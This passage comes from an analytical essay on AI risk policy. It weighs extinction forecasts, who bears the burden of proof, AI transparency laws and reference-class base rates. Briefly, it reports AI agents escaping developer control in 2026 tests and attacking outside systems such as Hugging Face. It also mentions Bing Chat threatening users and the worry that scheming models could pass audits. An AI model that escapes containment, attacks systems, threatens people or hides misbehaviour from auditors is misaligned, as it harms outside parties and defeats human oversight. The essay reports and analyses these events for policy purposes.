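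However, the chain is shortest in the case that worries Kokotajlo most, an AI company that automates its own research. Such a company does not have to wait for hospitals to reorganize or courts to change their rules, because it builds the tool, employs the users, and can reorganize itself as it likes. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence against a sudden acceleration inside one company.

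### Three ways to justify a probability

Someone who expects most of AI's effects to be slow might still want to know the probability of the worst one, extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such estimates. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. But a government has to justify its decisions to the public, and they see only three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

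One way to estimate a risk is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%, which is accurate enough for insurance. The reference classes people have proposed for extinction caused by AI include the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether companies will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

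Deduction from a theory can succeed where there are no past cases, as it does for catastrophic asteroid impacts. No human has seen an impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, give the energy needed to throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together, these give the probability of an impact that large.

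Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and even a correct estimate would not be enough to predict whether people would lose control of such an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a theory of how control fails, but no record of smaller cases from which to calculate how often it does.

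The remaining basis for estimating the risk is personal judgment. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, tried to persuade one another. Few changed their minds. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it. They also calculated that no realistic track record could show that a forecaster exaggerates very rare dangers.

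The numbers are also a poor way to communicate risk. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

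A commenter on their essay raised a further problem with using these figures. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary development. A low probability of extinction might mean that AI is harmless, or that people will work very hard to make it safe. If a government assumed AI was harmless and relaxed its safety efforts, the risk could rise above the estimate.

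### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor base their standard of proof on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not justify limits on people's freedom with controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans a company from releasing a model for anyone to download, it owes an explanation to the company and to everyone who would have used the model. A forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk does not provide that explanation unless the forecaster can say how they arrived at it.

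They infer that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions, who must defend their estimates, including against the suspicion that they are too high. The authors share that suspicion, since people who already fear AI are more likely to study or forecast its dangers. They grant that estimates could also be too low but set that possibility aside because nobody is using low estimates to justify restricting anyone.

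In effect, they add a harm of false alarms that the simple threshold formula leaves out, the wrong of coercing people without good reason. This addition is sensible, and it explains why someone might demand more evidence for a licensing law than for a research grant, even if both cost the same.

But the principle can also count against AI companies when the possible harm is extinction. A company that builds a system with some chance of killing everyone also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Reasonable people also reject the company's belief that the chance is negligible. Liberal states regularly stop people from endangering others. The burden of proof determines who has to give reasons for a restriction, but how strong those reasons must be still depends on how bad it would be to miss a real danger.

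Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take some action. They accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because these events happen often enough to reveal who is good at predicting them, but they have reservations about how the milestones are defined. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed. But because the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, they thought the answer meant little for policy.

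They also favor policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, such as research on AI risks, mandatory reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and stronger defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics. They call this approach resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks that nobody predicted. This is the most useful part of their position, because people can support these policies whether they put the risk at 0.01% or 20%.

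One of their recommendations fails their own test. They say that policies should remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Yet they want governments to promote competition, including through openly released models, while admitting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so the safety of releasing models openly depends on their view of AI being right.

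### Uncertainty in both directions

If nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, nobody can be confident that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid claiming that it is, but in 2024 they wrote that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another commenter asked how they could know. In the 2025 essay they answer that restrictions would leave a few companies in charge of AI, so that a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it, and fewer outsiders could study the dangers. These arguments are plausible, but they are informal reasoning about events that have never happened, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor object to in forecasters.

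Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of "speculative" risk does not justify complacency either. They call a risk speculative when it might be zero and further research could reveal its true size. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. It would have been unwise to skip those measurements because the risk was speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right.

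Forecasters have a more basic reply, that stating an opinion as a probability lets others compare it with theirs. Two people who both call extinction "a real possibility" may mean 1% and 40%, and they will not find out until they give numbers. Scott Alexander has defended assigning probabilities to unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him and object only to using badly supported numbers in public policy.

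That narrows the disagreement but does not remove it, because a decision implies a judgment about the probability of danger even if nobody states it. With the earlier threshold of 10%, a government that refuses to impose an effective restriction is acting as though the probability is below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this problem for policies that have few drawbacks and bring other benefits, since those are worth having at almost any probability, but not for a measure with large drawbacks, such as a long pause.

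### Is electricity a fair comparison?

Their position appears inconsistent. They reject every reference class for extinction because AI is unlike anything before it, yet they predict slow adoption by comparing AI to electricity.

The best answer is that predicting how fast AI will spread and estimating the probability of extinction require different evidence from the past. Historians can see how long electricity, computers and the internet took to spread, and why. The delays came largely from people and institutions, including habits, training, factory layouts and laws, and AI will have to spread through the same people and many of the same institutions. "Decades, not years" is also only a rough expectation that specific evidence could overturn. A probability of extinction would require past cases of people losing control of something more capable than themselves, and there are none. The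 authors say that events are unique only to a degree, and that past breakthroughs and disasters can still teach qualitative lessons.

I find no contradiction there, but the answer means that the record of electricity is evidence about harms that depend on widespread adoption and hardly any evidence about a harm that could begin in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that a reader could accept one without the other. Their safety argument rests on the claim that people can control AI systems by monitoring them, limiting their access and building in automatic shutoffs, without first making the systems' aims trustworthy.

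Critics say that AI differs from electricity in the respects that matter, because a generator could not redesign the factory around itself. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that AI may come to do everything people can do, including managing other AIs, and that the burden of proof now falls on those who doubt it. If AI does become that capable, it might do much of the kind of reorganizing that took factories 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles lie outside the technology. Even with a more capable system, people still have to wait for patients in a drug trial to get better or worse, and for legislators to change the law. This reply is persuasive for medicine but less so for industries that mostly produce software.

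Zuckerman is sympathetic to the thesis but worries that "normal" suggests machines that behave in understandable ways. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answered most questions with unrelated claims about South Africa. Electric motors also failed, but not in such unpredictable ways. The precautions that worked for earlier machines may not be enough for a system whose makers cannot predict how it will fail.

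*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may well describe some readers, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

Narayanan and Kapoor have added to the confusion by making their thesis sound weaker than it is. In 2025 they described its core as "almost tautological": AI affects society through a long causal chain, and people can intervene at many points along it. Hardly anyone would deny that, but it does not mean that the interventions will work or come in time, which are the claims a worried reader would want them to defend.

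### What the authors changed in 2026

In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. During 2026, AI agents repeatedly escaped their developers' control in tests and attacked outside systems, before any deployment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

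These concessions are substantial, because the slow stages of the chain offer no protection against a system that does damage before it becomes a product. The authors have also changed their tone on control. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without alignment did not "even seem particularly hard". They now say that known methods would have prevented the worst incident, but that control is not a solved problem and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They describe themselves as cautiously optimistic.

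They also claim some support from the same events. They had argued that dangerous behavior would appear gradually, and the agents' misbehavior did become public, to a fierce reaction, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This counts against the fear that the first sign of trouble will be a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that later systems will be as easy to catch, because investigators find the clumsy agents and may miss the others.

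The largest remaining question is whether AI will automate AI research, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. The 2025 essay gave it little space, which surprised Alexander, who considers it central. The authors replied that better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the technology, but they admitted in a note that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. By July 2026 Narayanan was presenting the framework as correct "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. Most of the essay's admirers seem to have taken a much less conditional claim from it.

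The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the condition will soon fail. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. AI's progress on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, helped change his mind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on such problems and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

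## The case for acting on incomplete evidence and requiring more

Many researchers and lawmakers take a position between the two described so far. They argue that the standard of proof should depend on the action, so that banning a model requires strong evidence and making companies report accidents requires very little. They also want governments to make AI companies produce the missing evidence instead of waiting for it. Three American states have begun to put this view into law. The dangers range from fraud to a permanent loss of control over AI, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

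### Why the evidence comes late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes its "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or waiting too long partly to gaps in the science. Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and tests poorly predict how a model will behave in use. Companies also have information that outsiders lack, such as what went wrong during development. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

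The table gives the 2026 edition's evidence on five dangers, as it stood in December 2025.

| Danger | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images | Well-documented harm | How common and how severe it is |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
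| Biological and chemical weapons | Several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices | How far material obstacles still stop attackers |
| Job losses | No effect on total employment; some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers | The size of future effects |
| Loss of control | Laboratory studies and theory; systems lacked the necessary abilities | Whether tests would reveal those abilities |

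Evidence can improve quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the previous edition, which still listed AI-enabled hacking, along with loss of control, among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. By the 2026 edition, the evidence on cybersecurity was robust. A government that began preparing when that edition appeared in February would have had five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hacking is only one case, though, and the evidence on loss of control may not develop in the same way.

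### What tobacco and oil companies knew

Casper and colleagues think that demanding more evidence can be a way to avoid regulation, and they cite tobacco and fossil fuels as their main precedents. Bommasani and colleagues describe both cases in detail. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies nevertheless paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and one executive declared, "Doubt is our product." The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, but the first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet.

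Oil companies are the closer parallel to AI because their evidence of danger came from forecasts rather than from people already harmed. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil researchers later modeled future warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

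Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which quotations come from these old campaigns and which from recent debates about AI. In 1965 a doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 members of Congress criticized a California AI bill for its emphasis on "hypothetical risks". The striking resemblance proves little, because people who say that evidence is lacking use much the same words whether they are hiding the evidence or correctly reporting that there is none.

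The two histories are better evidence about secrecy, because they show that companies may hold the decisive research for decades before outsiders see it. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency. In 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies also signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction, whereas cigarette makers never signed such a warning about their product. The danger proved real in both histories, so a fair comparison would have to include false alarms.

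### Biases in the research

Even honest research can give governments a distorted picture. Casper and colleagues first point out that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can train a model to stop making openly hostile remarks about a group, but subtler prejudice remains in the words it associates with that group.

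A record of past success can hide a danger that has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers disregard warnings. The remaining biases concern who does the research. AI researchers come mostly from a few countries and are richer than most people, so they may overlook problems such as caste discrimination in India. A review of 100 influential papers found that they emphasized performance far more than users' rights or ethics. Companies also do much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

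Most of these biases would lead people to underestimate harm. The list omits the opposite bias, which Narayanan and Kapoor suspect in people who study AI's dangers.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for industry influence in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and law. This counts against the version of the tobacco analogy in which companies swamp officials with technical material, since their comments would then be full of citations. It leaves open the main version, in which companies keep their findings to themselves, because those companies would also cite little.

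### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules help produce the missing evidence.

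The earlier example, with a miss costing 9 units of harm, a false alarm costing 1 and a threshold of 10%, shows how this could work. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 5% would not impose restrictions, and her expected loss is 0.45 units. Now suppose that a reporting law would reveal any run of near-disasters in time to act on it, with the same chances as before: 30% if the danger is real and 3% if it is not. She would restrict AI only if such reports came in, and her expected loss would be:

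0.05 × 0.70 × 9 + 0.95 × 0.03 × 1 ≈ 0.34

The law reduces her loss by about 0.11 units, so it is worth having if it does less than roughly a tenth as much harm as a needless restriction. She can therefore consistently oppose restrictions and support reporting. But the reduction depends on the reports arriving in time to warn her before the catastrophe.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals of this kind but do not connect them to particular trends. The last column of the table suggests what each group of goals could reveal.

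| Goals | What they could reveal |
|---|---|
| National AI institutes that study risks and test systems | Whether companies' accounts of capability are accurate |
| Registration of leading systems; basic facts about each one; records of computing power | How fast companies are scaling, and how few of them control the resources |
| Internal risk assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risk; security measures; shutdown procedures | Whether safety work suffers as companies race |
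| Monitoring after release; labels on AI-generated content; incident reports | Actual harm and narrow escapes |
| Access to documents for the public and officials; court comparisons between companies; protection for whistleblowers | Whether the other records are honest |

Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough, because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help their opponents in court. If documentation were required, companies would have to record the dangers, and courts could then compare their precautions with those of their rivals. By the paper's count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals, and the United States had met one, by having an AI institute.

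### Grading the evidence and fixing the response

The paper is partly a reply to a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by 17 researchers including Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report. They argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found the article's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, "unworkably vague", and objected that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that it did not disclose. Many of the same researchers wrote about the subject again in 2025. This time they listed such ties and made firmer proposals, including testing before release and protection for outside researchers.

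Anyone who asks for strong evidence needs a way to recognize it, and the AI field has no settled method for doing so. In medicine, expert panels use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means the panel is very confident the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably quite different. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Panels then lower the grade for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or indirect evidence, and can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

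Under these rules, most evidence on loss of control would get a poor grade, because laboratory demonstrations are only indirect evidence about systems in ordinary use. A poor grade does not rule out action, however, because GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients would probably die without it. The action threshold follows the same reasoning.

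*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that the conference should take the lead in establishing what experts agree on. It cites GRADE's framework for moving from evidence to decisions. Because large companies supply so many NeurIPS papers, the process would need many people from outside those companies to be credible.

Bommasani and colleagues accept a broader range of evidence than medicine does, including historical comparisons and simulations. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. However, that prediction rests on well-tested physics, so governments should consider simulations of AI disasters but give them less weight.

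They also advise governments to focus on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 in 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with a search engine and 12 in 1,000 succeed with an AI model. The marginal risk is 2 in 1,000, and attributing all 12 successes to the model would overstate its effect sixfold.

However, the answer depends on the baseline. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some companies measure a new model against the risk that existing models already pose. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10%, each one may look acceptable, but together they multiply the risk by 2.6. Comparing against a baseline also helps little with loss of control to a superintelligent system, since no earlier tool posed that risk.

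If-then rules set the response before the evidence arrives. American unemployment insurance, for example, extends benefits in a state when its unemployment rate passes a set level. A rule for AI might require specific safeguards if tests show that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon. People can agree on that rule without first agreeing on whether or when a model will be able to do this.

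Several AI companies have made commitments of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic added its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The weakness is that companies set their own conditions, and before a release, outsiders have no established way to check the company's judgment that the risk is acceptable.

The two groups now agree on most practical measures and differ mainly in how far they trust the existing evidence. Bommasani's group wants scientists to reach a consensus on that evidence and would require a high standard of evidence for heavy restrictions. Casper and colleagues think bias and secrecy have shaped the evidence too much for policymakers to rely on it when deciding which risks deserve attention, so they want records from every leading developer, whatever the suspected danger. Both positions are reasonable, but the second is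 safer for dangers that only a company could observe.

### What three states require

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked for the California report. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, drew on the report for a new law, SB 53 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025). New York and Illinois followed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

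All three laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the deadlines in the table, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the audits.

| Law | In force from | Deadline for incident reports | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Protection for whistleblowers |
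| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | – | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

Frameworks record a company's promises, so comparing successive versions could show whether competition is weakening its standards. Incident reports come closest to the strong evidence in the earlier example, which was a run of near-disasters. Audits can establish whether a company keeps its promises, and an outsider may judge the evidence more harshly than the company does, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's risk report. These provisions do not measure consolidation.

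The first major test of SB 53 was discouraging. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned of the attack anyway, but a law meant to produce evidence did not require a report of the year's most informative event. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but after the attack it wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

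Lobbying helps explain the law's limits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), adds that late amendments reduced the group of employees the law protects. This matters for evidence because employees may be the only people who know that a company has left something out of its reports.

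### Too much regulation or too little

Some critics think that with these laws, lawmakers are regulating first and looking for a reason afterwards. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would create new rules only once researchers understand AI's marginal risks. Other critics fear that the paperwork will lead to heavier restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. They add that the resulting information can lead to restrictions only by persuading policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information.

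This is a strong defense of incident reports, which even Narayanan and Kapoor support. It is less convincing for independent assessments of every leading system, which take more money and access. Information can also mislead. If the number of AI users doubles and incidents rise by 50%, journalists will report more incidents even though the rate per user has fallen by a quarter. Governments therefore need figures on use as well as harm. Because the 15 goals do not depend on any particular risk, no finding would show that the rules had become unnecessary. Legislators could address this by giving each rule an expiry date.

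Others worry that gathering evidence will replace action. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder is the middle of that year. If he is right, legislators will have little time to respond to what the auditors find. The most dangerous systems might also pass the audits if Hobbhahn is right about scheming.

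The usual reply is that evidence-gathering is only a beginning. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, say that the law should not be the last word. They want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own research. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers OpenAI, a small example of the entanglement that worries Casper and colleagues.)

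That reply depends on a good plan for what comes next. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own precautions, and none of the 15 goals specifies a finding that would trigger a restriction. A legislature could specify one. For example, if a company's agents escaped a test environment twice in a year, the company could be required to suspend work on that model until independent reviewers approved its containment. Skeptics who expect no such escapes would give up little by agreeing, and the rule would spare people who do expect them from having to argue the whole case again after each one.

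## Which reference class and which base rate apply

Legislators who write a rule suspending work on a model after two escapes in a year are treating two as an alarming number. Whether it is depends on the base rate, and to find one, they must first decide what to count. They could count escapes by that company's agents, escapes by every company's agents, or leaks from laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. These would give different rates, and legislators cannot choose among them from the data alone.

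This is the reference class problem. J. Doe, the 80-year-old American in the earlier example, had one death rate as an American and another as an American over 75. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem also affects most other ways of understanding probability, including the view that a probability is a personal judgment. Calling a 5% risk of catastrophe "just my opinion" therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional on a description of the case. The two death rates then don't contradict each other, but Doe still has to decide which one to plan by.

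Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, show that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, such as an insurer with a million customers. These methods cannot solve it for a single case, such as Doe's or a catastrophe caused by AI.

Forecasters usually have to choose between a broad reference class with many cases, most of which resemble AI only slightly, and a narrow one with closer matches but very few of them.

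### Seventy clean years or three

Suppose the danger is an AI catastrophe that kills millions of people, through misuse or loss of control. It has never happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance p every year and that, before any evidence comes in, every value of p from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is the average of p, weighted by how well each value explains the clean record:

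∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with p running from 0 to 1

The effect is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without.

Researchers have worked on AI for about seventy years, which gives a 1/72 chance of catastrophe each year, or 1.4%. People have used AI agents widely for only about three years, which gives a yearly chance of 1/5, or 20%. Over the next ten years, the same assumptions give a 12% chance of catastrophe based on the seventy-year record and a 71% chance based on the three-year record.

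Neither figure is trustworthy. The 20% comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, because three years are too few to outweigh it. The rule would give the same 20% for a catastrophe caused by any three-year-old product, however safe. The 1.4% is based on more years, but most of them are irrelevant. A chess program in 1965 could not have killed millions of people whatever its designers did, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about systems that can break into computer networks. Both calculations also assume a constant risk, which people who worry about scaling deny.

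The record does rule something out. If the yearly risk had been 6.4%, there would have been only a 1% chance of seventy years without a catastrophe, so a constant risk above that level is hard to believe. Three clean years rule out only risks above about 78%. (For extinction, even this reasoning is shaky, because nobody would be alive to observe any other record.)

Both answers use the same fact, that no catastrophe has occurred, and they differ by a factor of 14 only because they start counting from different dates. Anyone who quotes such a figure should therefore justify the start date.

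### Mammoths, asteroids and car recalls

Narayanan and Kapoor reject every reference class proposed so far for extinction caused by AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff instead collected as many reference classes as he could, to give people starting points they could adjust. He asked what might happen in the first ten or fifty years after AI surpasses humans. The table gives the fifty-year results from four of his classes.

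| Class | What he estimated | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction, given that none has caused it | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
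| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | near 0–58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of resources it takes over | near 0–50% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |

Freitas-Groff combines his reference classes in different ways and gets a probability of human extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. For the share of humanity's resources that AI would control, he gets 5–60%, with averages of about 16–26%. This control need not be a disaster, since AI could manage the resources on people's behalf.

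The 6.69% is an average share of animal species that died out, or that biologists expect to die out, after a more capable species arrived. Reading it as the chance that AI kills everyone requires assuming that people facing AI are like a randomly chosen species facing a new rival. Freitas-Groff notes that the figure could be too high because people design the AI, or too low because AI might improve itself. He also assumes that AI would act faster than a biological species, so his fifty years are partly a measure of computation.

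Within this class, the same extinctions give different base rates depending on what one thinks AI resembles. About half of all species of large animals, such as mammoths, went extinct after humans spread around the world. Freitas-Groff treats this as a base rate of 50% if AI resembles humans. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the rate falls to 6.25% if AI resembles an average great ape. It falls to 0.11% if AI resembles an average primate, because there are about 450 primate species.

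The class of threatening inventions has a similar problem. Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule, the Jeffreys prior, which gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2) after n harmless cases. Counting each threatening invention separately, he estimated a 0.6% chance of extinction from the next one. Grouping the inventions into categories raised the estimate about eightfold, to 5%. Those results correspond to about 80 inventions and nine categories. He considers the estimates from this class upper bounds, because they ignore the hundreds of thousands of years that humanity has already survived.

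The choice of average makes an even larger difference. High estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, while very small ones sharply lower a geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes a root. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. Freitas-Groff also weighted the estimates, averaged odds instead of probabilities for the geometric mean, and replaced zeros with the next-smallest value, since a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean cuts his estimate of species lost from 6.69% to 0.524%, a factor of 13, and the share of resources taken from 5.99% to 0.0141%, a factor of more than 400.

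The arithmetic mean is the better choice if the classes are rival accounts of what AI will be like. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will affect people as early humans affected large animals, and a 50% chance of extinction if it does. That possibility alone adds 5 percentage points to the total risk, however small the other estimates are. The geometric mean is better for combining several forecasters' noisy guesses at the same quantity. But the arithmetic mean still depends on how the classes are weighted, and Freitas-Groff set the weights partly by intuition, giving the most to the species class.

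Some of his averages are also wrong. Extrapolating from deaths in AI incidents, he estimates the chance of an incident that kills all 8 billion people at between 0 and 0.104%, but he reports a geometric mean of 0.139%, which is higher than any of the estimates. His estimates of the share of the economy that AI might automate run from 34.3% to 69.3%, but he reports an arithmetic mean of 30.5%, which is lower than all of them. He describes the work as rough and warns against treating it as the last word, and these errors are another reason not to quote its decimals as measurements.

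The extrapolation from AI incidents would be weak even without the mistake. Freitas-Groff says that none of the curves he tried passed a test of fit. titotal shows that the method fails even with far better data. Researchers compiled records of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, and the death tolls followed a clear pattern. Extending that pattern to the death of the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. But the recorded death tolls span about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the line could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The AI data include far fewer deaths, and those deaths involve today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

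Critics call this method "reference class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. His collection is valuable mainly for the second reason. In it, fear of extinction depends heavily on the comparison with humans and other animals, while comparisons with asteroids and similar threats give estimates about a thousand times lower. People who disagree can then discuss whether AI will compete with humanity as a new species does, which is a better question than whether the risk is 4% or 0.03%.

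### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Another possible reference class is past warnings about new technologies. The share of them that proved true would be evidence of how seriously to take warnings about AI, at least for harms such as accidents and misuse.

The European Environment Agency published a two-volume history, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. In every case in the first volume, someone gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

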